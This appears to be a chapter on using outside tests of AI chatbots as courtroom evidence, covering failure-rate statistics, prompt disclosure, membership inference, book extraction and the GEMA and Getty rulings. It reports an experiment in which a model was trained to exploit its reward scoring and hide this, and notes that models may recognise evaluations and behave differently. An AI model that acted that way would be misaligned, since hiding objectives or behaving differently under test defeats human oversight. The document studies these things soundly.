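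The prompts should resemble what real users type and include cases with different right answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version had nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime", so a test on non-prime numbers would have shown a large improvement. The ibuprofen test also needs some prompts from people who can safely take the drug, because otherwise a chatbot that warned everybody would get a perfect score.

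Outsiders can't see what users ask, so they have to find substitutes for real questions. De la Fuente and colleagues consulted current and former election officials. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a larger test that took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Both methods are sensible, though people may well write differently to a chatbot than they type into a search box. Results also vary by language. De la Fuente and colleagues found 71% of replies accurate and complete in English but only 55% in Spanish. In Gardner's test, 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, against 14% for the same questions in English. Refusals therefore need their own category, since dropping them would give quite different rates from counting them as failures.

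The tester then fixes and records the settings, including the exact model name, the date, the interface, any system prompt, the user's location, whether web search is on, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. De la Fuente and colleagues used each model's free default version with search on, left the temperature at the provider's default, and sent each prompt in a new conversation. Those settings are suitable for testing what a first-time user would see. The woman in the ibuprofen case may have had months of saved memory when she asked her question, so her expert should also replay her whole conversation up to that point.

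Because chance affects each reply, a model can give both a safe answer and a dangerous one to the same prompt. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt once and warn readers to treat differences between models as indicative rather than exact. That is reasonable for a survey of many questions on a limited budget, but a lawsuit usually depends on one question, so repeats matter more. If an answer appears in forty of a hundred runs, the company can hardly dismiss it as a fluke.

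Two people should grade each answer without knowing which model wrote it or which result the client wants. When harm is rare, graders can agree often just by chance. If each grader marked 3% of the answers as harmful at random, they would still agree about 94% of the time, because nearly all their marks would be "harmless". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance. For those two graders, it would be about zero. De la Fuente and colleagues had seven analysts grade the answers to the ordinary voter questions after a language model had looked for possible errors, and then had analysts independently review a sample of 300 answers.

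The tester also has to keep every result, including the runs that produced nothing harmful, because six harmful answers out of 200 would worry a jury much more than six out of 20,000.

### Working out the failure rate

Suppose the expert makes 200 runs and gets six harmful replies. The observed rate is 3%, but another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One standard version, the Wilson interval, contains every rate *p* that satisfies this condition:

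|0.03 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 200)

Solving it gives a range of about 1.4% to 6.4%. With ten times as many runs and the same observed rate (60 harmful replies in 2,000 runs), the range would narrow to about 2.3% to 3.8%.

A test that finds no harmful replies needs similar care. If the true rate of harmful replies were 1%, the chance of getting 300 harmless ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a tester who sees no harm in 300 runs can rule out rates much above 1%, but not 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* runs with no harmful replies. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 such runs. Small rates can matter when a product has many users. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* reports that some 230 million people were already asking ChatGPT health and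 wellness questions each week when OpenAI announced a dedicated health service. One percent of them would be 2.3 million people.

Both calculations assume that the runs are independent, which they are not if the expert sends the same few prompts repeatedly. Suppose the 200 runs consist of 20 prompts sent ten times each, and all six harmful replies came from one prompt. The expert has found one prompt that failed 60% of the time and 19 that never failed, which is a different finding from a general failure rate of 3%. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 runs carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the interval around 3% widens to roughly 0.7% to 11.5%.

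### Why the rate among users is different

A failure rate measured on an expert's prompts, however precise, can differ from the share of users who received a harmful answer. To calculate that share, the expert would have to multiply the failure rate for each kind of prompt by the proportion of users who send it, and add up the results. Suppose the chatbot fails 30% of the time when someone asking about ibuprofen mentions blood-pressure tablets, and 1% of the time otherwise. The overall failure rate is about 1.6% if 2% of the people who ask about ibuprofen mention such tablets, and 12.6% if 40% do. The expert can measure both failure rates from outside, but only the company can count how many people mention the tablets.

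*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, gives an example of such a count. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and that about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Outsiders could not have produced these figures and cannot easily check them.

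A company can cite a low rate among users to play down a high rate in a test. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in a November 2025 letter to the court OpenAI (2025) cited an estimate from the publishers' own expert. By OpenAI's account, the expert had found relevant outputs in between 0.001% and 0.006% of a sample of 20 million user logs, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI complained that the publishers were backing away from this concession. The Times' tests drew out long passages of its articles with prompts chosen for that purpose. Whatever the correct rate in the logs, it doesn't contradict those results, because the tests show what the model could produce rather than what users happened to receive.

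The woman in the ibuprofen case probably doesn't need the rate among users. Her claim concerns people who ask questions like hers, and a company's duty to warn depends on how severe an injury is and how easy it would be to warn people, as well as how often the injury happens. The rate matters much more to a regulator deciding which risks to tackle first, or to a publisher trying to show that a chatbot took its readers.

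### Models that change or disappear

These tests only work while the model is still available. Most of the product liability suits against OpenAI concern GPT-4o, which the company released in May 2024 and retired in February 2026. Cen and colleagues list model updates and retirements among the barriers to evidence. Developers often keep older dated versions available to programmers for a while after removing them from the app, so a plaintiff should check quickly whether one survives. If one does, the expert still has to show that it matches the version in the app, which OpenAI sometimes updated without changing the name.

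A product can also change during a test. States United's *AI and Elections* describes 497 answers that researchers collected from Google's AI and ChatGPT in September and October 2025, and another 402 from January and February 2026. Google's answers changed during the work, apparently more for election questions than for others. The dated answers are good evidence of that change. When the researchers asked Google's AI why its answers had changed, its reply mentioned accuracy and making AI search more profitable. That reply is poor evidence of Google's motives, because a language model has no reliable information about its developer's decisions and can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

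Suppose only a newer model is available, and it warns about ibuprofen every time. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars the woman from using a later safety improvement, such as this warning, to prove negligence or a defect. But if the company disputes that it could have built the warning in earlier, the judge can admit the improvement to show that this was feasible.

Comparing the model with a competitor's product from the same period avoids that problem. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers to ordinary voter questions accurate and complete, against 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. With 150 questions for each model, a gap of 25 points is far too large to be sampling error, and a lawyer could use it to argue that a safer design existed. The two-point gap between Sonnet and Grok 4.3, which scored 66%, could easily be sampling error.

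### The app and the developer interface

Testers who need thousands of answers usually use the developer interface, or API, which lets a program send prompts automatically. People harmed by a chatbot have usually used the app. Both may run the same model, but the app can add a system prompt, filters, memory and special safeguards. De la Fuente and colleagues used APIs for five of their six models and acknowledge that voters might see different answers. They had no comparable API for the sixth, from Meta, so they typed the prompts into the chatbot by hand, and they caution that its results can't be compared directly with the others.

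The test Gardner describes set off a public argument about this in the autumn of 2026. Her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, had hired the consultancy Dewey Digital to run it, and Dewey collected more than 150,000 answers from seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers to questions about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

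Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface. That addresses the objection, but its weight depends on how many questions the nonprofit repeated there and how soon after the first test. The results of de la Fuente and colleagues can't resolve the dispute, because they also reached Claude through an API, and their 36% figure for inadequate answers includes incomplete ones.

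Anthropic's objection is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large any error was. A tester could measure this by sending the same questions to the app and the API on the same days and having graders mark the answers without knowing which interface produced them. Detecting a drop in wrong answers from 33% to 25% with reasonable reliability would take about 500 independent answers from each interface.

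Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test of whether two interfaces serve the same model, which doesn't require grading any answers. The tester sends both interfaces the same prompts several times and measures how similar the replies are, for example by counting the positions at which two replies have the same character. The test statistic is the average similarity among the first interface's replies, plus the average among the second's, minus twice the average similarity between replies from different interfaces. It should be close to zero if all the replies come from the same source. The tester then shuffles the replies between the two groups at random many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the interfaces differ.

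Gao and colleagues used this test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, and found that 11 produced output measurably different from the original model's. In trials with known alterations, the test detected the change 77% of the time in the median case, using about ten replies per prompt.

An expert who used this method on a closed model would have no original weights to compare with, only the app and the API. A significant difference could come from a different model, system prompt, filter or temperature, and it might not affect safety. If the test finds no difference, the sample may have been too small. The method is most useful as a first check, before the expert compares the rates of harmful answers directly.

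### The New York Times exhibits

Companies also object that testers provoke the bad answers with unnatural prompts. The best-known example is OpenAI's response to the complaint the New York Times filed in December 2023. Exhibit J of the complaint contained a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing Times articles nearly word for word when prompted with the beginning of each one. OpenAI responded that the newspaper may have "intentionally manipulated prompts" and "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts" (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'*). In a court filing the next month, OpenAI said that the Times had paid someone to hack its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts. The newspaper's lawyers answered that they had only used the product to look for evidence of copying.

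How much this objection matters depends on what the exhibit is meant to prove. A model can't reproduce several paragraphs of a news article by luck, so even one success in ten thousand attempts is strong evidence that the model had learned the text (the tests for training data rely on this). OpenAI partly conceded the point by calling such copying a "rare bug" that it was trying to eliminate. But a hundred examples are weak evidence that readers use ChatGPT to avoid paying for Times articles, unless the Times also reports how many attempts failed and gives some reason to think that ordinary users write such prompts.

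More than two years later, the parties were still fighting over that missing information. In March 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Ona Wang to let it question the consultant who worked on Exhibit J and to order the publishers to hand over the prompts and outputs behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Who paid for a test can also matter. OpenAI writes in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the publishers' lawyers had failed to disclose that they funded a key study they cited, and that the publishers withdrew it in October 2026 after the court granted OpenAI's motion.

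The company would find it harder to accuse the woman in the ibuprofen case of manipulation, because she wrote her question before she thought of suing. Her expert should report the results for her exact words separately from those for any variations. If the chatbot fails only after the expert has rephrased the question thirty times, the company's objection is a good one.

### Whether testers must disclose failed prompts

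Good scientific practice requires testers to disclose every prompt, including those that produced nothing useful, but a lawyer preparing a lawsuit has reasons to keep them private. US law protects work product, the material that lawyers and their helpers prepare for litigation. Opinion work product, which reveals a lawyer's thinking, gets nearly absolute protection. The other side can obtain the rest, called fact work product, if it shows a substantial need and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship.

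In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the court issued opposite rulings on the disclosure of test prompts within two months. Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and other writers had attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to their complaint as evidence that OpenAI had trained the model on them. The plaintiffs agreed to hand over the prompts behind those summaries, but not their account settings or the tests that had failed. In June 2024 Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered them to disclose the rest, as Zolner and Farrior (2025) recount. He considered the failed tests closer to fact work product, and found that the plaintiffs had in any case given up protection by relying on the successful ones. The plaintiffs had suggested that OpenAI could run its own tests, but he replied that it could not replicate theirs without the exact prompts and settings.

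In August the district judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, overruled him. She reasoned that the prompts were opinion work product because the lawyers had written them and they revealed how the lawyers thought ChatGPT should be questioned. OpenAI had not met the stricter test for waiver for such material. In October a New York court denied a similar motion in the Times case but left room for another attempt. Music publishers suing Anthropic won the same protection in California in May 2025. The court said Anthropic was asking for a "sweeping subject-matter waiver", according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

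Illman had the stronger argument about statistics, since nobody can calculate a failure rate from the failures alone. Martínez-Olguín's ruling lets the authors keep the other results private, but OpenAI can still tell a jury that the authors selected the examples.

People who run tests on their own are in a weaker position. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a New York judge held that documents a client had made with an AI tool on his own initiative, and later sent to his lawyers, were neither privileged nor protected as work product. Inside Class Actions (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that submissions were not confidential under the tool's terms and suggests that a business product with confidentiality terms might have led to a different result. If the woman in the ibuprofen case tries on her own to make the chatbot repeat its mistake, the company may be able to obtain records of every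 attempt, including those in which the chatbot warned her properly.

Her lawyers could first run private trials to find out whether there is a problem. If there is, they could hire an expert to design a new test, write down the plan in advance and keep all the results. Federal rules require an expert who will testify to disclose the facts and data considered in forming an opinion, so the other side would learn of any runs in the second test that didn't show the problem. Including those runs would also make the measured failure rate believable.

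### What black-box tests can miss

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. One reason is that testers can try only the inputs they think of, so they may never find a rare phrase that triggers dangerous behaviour. Another is that they see only the combined effect of the model, its filters and its hidden instructions, so they can't easily tell which of these failed.

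A 2025 experiment supported the argument. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed. This is suggestive at best, because the experiment involved only four teams and one artificial model. It also doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

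Later work has also found that models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues found that the best models could tell test material from real conversations far better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model behaves more carefully when a prompt looks artificial, an outside test will understate the danger, which is another reason to use real users' words in the prompts.

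Cen and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing in their 2026 study that one kind of access can often replace another. A party without access to a model's internals might learn as much from queries, enough computing power and user logs. They also report the opposing argument that outputs are not enough when several explanations fit the same behaviour but only some would make the company liable. A harmful answer about ibuprofen could come from a gap in the training data that nobody had noticed, or from a decision to weaken a warning that users found annoying. A jury would see the second case very differently, but the answers would look identical from outside.

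Black-box access limits an auditor more than it does most plaintiffs, because an auditor certifying that a model is safe has to rule out failures nobody has seen yet. A plaintiff already knows of one failure and needs to show that it recurs, which ordinary queries can do quite well.

### Legal risks for testers

Testing someone else's model can break a contract. Anthropic's consumer terms have prohibited automated access to its services except through an API key, and OpenAI's terms have barred users from extracting output automatically or bypassing safety measures. OpenAI accused the Times of violating its terms with the prompts behind the exhibits. A tester who follows such terms has to either type thousands of prompts into the app by hand or use the API, in which case the company can object that the results don't show how the app behaves.

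The most common penalty is probably the loss of an account. The image generator Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film artist, after he showed that it could reproduce scenes from well-known films. A criminal charge is much less likely. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, punishes unauthorised access to computers, and researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms might count. Christian Sandvig, the expert the court excluded in the Michigan unemployment case, and others challenged the law because they wanted to use fake accounts to test job sites for discrimination. In 2020 a federal judge held that merely violating a site's terms of service was not a crime under the act. The Supreme Court read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* the next year, but left open whether limits written into a contract can ever make access unauthorised. Neither decision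 prevents a company from suing for breach of contract.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. First, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems. Second, it would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies approve researchers, or by offering a transparent appeal. The same year, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt people who test generative AI from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the obstacles to testing, such as suspended accounts, came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms and not from that law.

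A safe harbour of this kind would help academics more than plaintiffs. Longpre and colleagues modelled it on computer security, where researchers usually tell the company about a flaw before publishing it. An expert working for an injured person may have good reason not to warn the company, because it could change the model before the test is finished. Once a case reaches discovery, a plaintiff can ask the judge to order access for testing, and the company's terms of service then matter much less.

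## Outside tests of what a model was trained on

Outsiders can also query a model to find out which texts its developer used to train it. Copyright claimants need this information to prove copying, and people whose private records may be in a dataset need it too. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) used hospital discharge records as one of its test cases, since learning that someone's record is in such a dataset reveals that the person was a patient. In an injury case, evidence that a company trained its chatbot on posts encouraging suicide could support a claim that it chose its data carelessly.

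Outsiders have two main ways to test whether a model was trained on a particular text. One is to try to make the model reproduce the text word for word. The other, called membership inference, is to measure how well the model predicts the text and judge from this whether the text was in the training data.

### Verbatim reproduction

The standard test uses a passage of 100 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The tester gives the model the first 50 as a prompt, called a prefix, and checks whether it continues with the other 50. Researchers call a success "extraction" and treat it as evidence of memorization, meaning that the model's weights encode the passage in some form. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes this inference as uncontroversial in machine learning, because the model has no other source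 for the words. The inference holds only if the tester has switched off web search, since otherwise the chatbot may be copying from a live page.

The match has to be long enough to rule out chance. A model's probability of producing a passage is the product of its probabilities for each token. Suppose a model that has never seen an article gives each correct next token a probability of one half, which is generous for ordinary prose. It would get five tokens in a row right one time in 32, but 50 in a row only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words.

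Completing even 50 tokens verbatim is weak evidence of memorization if the text is predictable. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it will complete a 50-token passage about 60% of the time without having memorized it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of predictable text such as the alphabet, a run of dates in December and a list of US presidents with their terms of office. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), many of the passages that a small open model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

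A model that reproduces the first line of a famous novel could have learned it from thousands of web pages, so the quotation doesn't show that the company had the book. Several thousand consecutive words are much harder to explain this way, but they still don't show which copy the company used or whether the company paid for it.

As a more general safeguard, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* running the same procedure on similar texts that the model can't have seen. They show why with an earlier method that searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence. The method succeeded with a well-known quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also succeeded with a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the company had trained the model, so its success with the Gretzky quotation was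 not evidence of memorization.

The unseen texts also give the tester a way to set the error rate. If there are *N* of them, the tester scores each one, scores the suspect passage in the same way, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If none of 99 texts from outside the training data scores as high as the suspect passage, *p* is 0.01. When Cooper and colleagues compared Wikipedia passages in this way, the open model OLMo 2 32B completed about 7.5% of the ten-token passages from its training data and about 1.8% of those from outside it. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

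### Books recovered from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked the model to continue, and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that came in the right order. Their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

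| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation run | Complied with the first request directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | Yes |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | No |

They also recovered more than 94% of three other books from Claude, including George Orwell's *1984*, which is still under copyright in the United States. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, but even a small share can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok came to about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and none of the models got past the first step. One novel is a small control, but a large one isn't necessary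 to rule out chance when a match runs to thousands of words.

These figures show what is possible rather than what is typical, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model had memorized heavily and reported the most successful run for each. They also used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by the results. GPT-4.1's low figure doesn't show that OpenAI used less of the book, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, and a more intensive procedure recovered more text. In general, a failed extraction is not evidence that a text was missing from the training data.

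Whether a company trained on the books doesn't depend on whether ordinary users behave like this, though the company can raise that objection, as with the New York Times exhibits. Authors have sometimes gone to court without any extraction evidence. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in the 2025 rulings in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown the models reproducing substantial parts of their books.

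Plaintiffs can also choose the wrong study. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports testing GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books after further training. Its highest results suggest that a model could reproduce 85–90% of a book. The researchers prompted the models with detailed plot summaries, collected 100 replies for each excerpt, and counted a word as covered if it fell within any match of five or more words. Cooper objects that five-word matches are often coincidences and that the summaries supplied many of the names, events and phrases. In 24 combinations of book and model, no reply matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row, yet the study reports coverage of between 20% and 51%.

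The missing control is the most serious of these problems. The researchers never ran the procedure on books published after the models' training, so nobody knows how much coverage an unseen book would get. Cooper helped develop a competing measure, but his criticism doesn't depend on it. He also accepts that the study found real continuous passages, the longest about 460 words. He published his objections because current and prospective plaintiffs had told him they wanted to cite the study in court. Plaintiffs would be safer citing the long passages and leaving out the percentages.

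### Membership inference

Models never reproduce most of their training texts word for word, so a claimant may have to rely on membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data. The tester scores each text, commonly by its loss. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so a low loss means that the model predicted the text well. The tester flags every text whose loss falls below a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unseen texts that it flags.

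Suppose a test flags 10% of the texts a model was trained on and 1% of other texts. A flag then multiplies the odds that the model was trained on a text by ten. If the other evidence made those odds even, they are now ten to one, a probability of about 91%, which easily meets the civil standard of proof. If only one in a hundred such texts was in the training data, a flag raises the probability from 1% to only about 9%. The absence of a flag is very weak evidence that a text wasn't used, because the test misses 90% of the texts that were.

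This reasoning depends on knowing that the test flags only 1% of texts the model wasn't trained on. If the true rate is 5%, a flag only doubles the odds that the model was trained on the text, and if it is 10%, a flag leaves those odds unchanged.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an outsider can't establish the test's false positive rate for a commercial model. A court needs to know how likely the test would be to flag the text if the company had trained the same model without it. Measuring that directly would mean retraining the model many times without the text, which would require the company's dataset, its methods and an enormous budget.

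Testers therefore estimate the rate from comparable texts that the model can't have seen. A newspaper might use articles it published after the model's training cutoff. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model may predict them less well for that reason alone, which would make the test seem more accurate than it is. Das and others found that on several published benchmarks, simple classifiers that didn't use the model at all separated "seen" from "unseen" texts better than the best membership tests.

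The newspaper could instead compare articles from just before and just after the cutoff. This makes the two groups more alike, but the result covers only those weeks. The company may also have collected the newspaper's website a year before the cutoff. The test would then look for articles that were never in the data and miss thousands of older articles that the company did collect.

Another proposed test compares how well a model predicts the published text and unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would still predict the "Harry Potter" version better, because many pages in its training data discuss Harry Potter. The same objection weakens the evidence from book summaries in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, since a model can learn a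 book's plot from reviews.

In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests often flag examples a model was not trained on if they closely resemble its training data. They described how a company could use this weakness in court by running an auditor's own test on such examples and showing the judge how often it was wrong.

A civil court doesn't need an exact error rate. In the example above, a flag would be some evidence for the claimant at any false-positive rate below 10%. But the claimant has to give the court some reason to believe that the rate is that low, and Zhang and colleagues' argument applies to rough estimates as well as exact ones.

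### Later replies

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that an average error rate guarantees nothing about a single text, and proposes controlling the share of mistakes in a whole set of identified texts. Cooper and colleagues' calibrated comparison gives a known false-positive rate if the unseen texts are similar to the suspect one. They concede that testers can only do their best to ensure this.

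The most informative reply is an experiment by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer publishes its data and methods. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. For comparison, they used the developer's own version of the model, trained without these documents. Zhang and colleagues had said outsiders could never have such a comparison.

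In each of 4,832 pairs of documents, one was inserted once into the model's training data and the other was left out. Training improved the model's predictions more for the inserted document in 85% of the pairs. This effect was clear on average but too small to identify single documents. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the main test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents, and tests that used no comparison model detected at most 1.6%. If 5% of the documents under suspicion had been in the training data, only 17% of those the main test flagged would have been in it.

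The test would work better for some claimants. Short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer site were much easier to identify than long papers when the researchers set a separate threshold for them. Papers were also easier to identify when the model had been trained on them repeatedly. The test identified 79% of those used eight times, although this figure rests on only about 100 pairs.

A publisher with thousands of articles could have a much stronger case than the author of one essay, because small effects add up across documents. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate. But the publisher would need properly matched articles that the model had not seen. The model also got better at predicting scientific papers that the researchers had never inserted into its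 training data, apparently because it had trained on similar ones. This improvement was almost twice the effect of inserting a paper, so a badly chosen comparison could make an innocent company look guilty however many documents the publisher tested.

These tests need the probability of every token, which developers of closed models often don't provide. A small open model is only a rough guide to how a much larger commercial one would behave.

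### Planted markers

Data owners can avoid the problem of finding comparable unseen texts if they act before the company collects their data. A website owner could generate 1,000 random strings of characters, pick one at random, hide it in a page and keep the other 999 secret. Later, a tester ranks all 1,000 by how well the model predicts them. If the company never trained on the published string, that string is no more likely than the others to rank near the top. Its chance of ranking among the best *k* of *N* strings is then at most *k*/*N*, so counting a place in the top ten as evidence of training gives a false-positive rate of no more than 1%. Zhang and colleagues prove this bound and recommend the method.

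For the proof to hold, the owner has to choose the string at random and keep a record of the whole list it came from, preferably with someone independent, so that nobody can accuse the owner of choosing the string after seeing the results. The string must also be meaningless enough that no other website will quote it. Even then, the method can miss real copying, because a company may strip out hidden text or odd strings before training.

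A watermark spreads the signal through the wording of a text. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), the owner makes several watermarked rewordings of a text, publishes one, and later tests whether the model predicts the published version better than the private ones. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a method that is more practical for closed models because it needs only the model's replies and a secret key. It detects data used for fine-tuning but not data used in the much larger first stage of training. Both methods require the owner to publish reworded text, which a news agency might accept but a poet probably wouldn't.

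*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that recovering one arrangement of markers from a model could multiply the odds that it was trained on the marked text by 73. That would be powerful evidence in court, but the figure comes from simulations, not from markers recovered from a commercial model. None of these methods helps an author whose unmarked book was already circulating online when the company collected its data.

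### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court found verbatim reproduction persuasive in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports GEMA's argument that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple queries. The court compared the lyrics with the replies and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. GEMA didn't have to defend elaborate prompts like those OpenAI attacked in the New York Times case.

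The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form and held that this was itself copying under German law, as Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains. ChatGPT's replies were therefore evidence of a second infringement inside the model. The court also held that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover memorizing or reproducing the lyrics, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. GEMA lost only on a claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

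The ruling covers only these nine lyrics, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, and it is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case could eventually reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to the law firm MME (2026).

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the Munich ruling, Getty Images lost most of its case in London against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had unusually good evidence that the model was trained on its images, because the model sometimes produced pictures with Getty's watermarks. The watermarks served the same purpose as deliberately planted markers, although they couldn't identify any particular photograph. Stability accepted that at least some of Getty's images were in the training data.

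By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* recounts, and it dropped its claim that the training had infringed its copyright. No test of the model's outputs could have provided that evidence, because a picture doesn't reveal where the computers that trained the model were. According to *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge later had the court's order record that Getty's training claims were "fought all the way to closing submissions and then abandoned", to prevent anyone from suggesting that she had ruled on them.

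The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had dealt in an "infringing copy" by making the model available in the UK. The judge held that it had not, because the model's weights did not contain copies of Getty's works. According to the law firm CMS, Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over old outputs bearing its iStock and Getty Images watermarks.

In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on copyright but refused to let Stability appeal on trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if it contains no actual copy, as Tobitt (2025) reports. The Munich court, by contrast, had found the lyrics inside the model. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to because the courts had different evidence and applied different laws.

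### Why proof of training does not prove loss

Even perfect proof that a company trained on a text doesn't show that the text's owner lost anything as a result. Cooper distinguishes memorization and extraction from market substitution, in which people use the copy instead of the original. Few readers will spend $120 to extract a slightly faulty copy of *Harry Potter* from a chatbot when they can buy the book for much less. To show lost sales, an author would need evidence of what readers did, such as sales figures or chat logs.

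Some copyright owners can recover money without this evidence, because US law offers statutory damages for works registered in time, and these don't require proof of actual loss. But market harm still matters to fair use, and the authors who sued Meta lost because they lacked evidence of it. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a New York court for summary judgment against book authors on the similar ground that they had suffered "no meaningful harm" (OpenAI, 2026). In an earlier case, a judge dismissed claims by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet that OpenAI had removed copyright information from their articles. According to OpenAI, the sites had not shown any specific harm.

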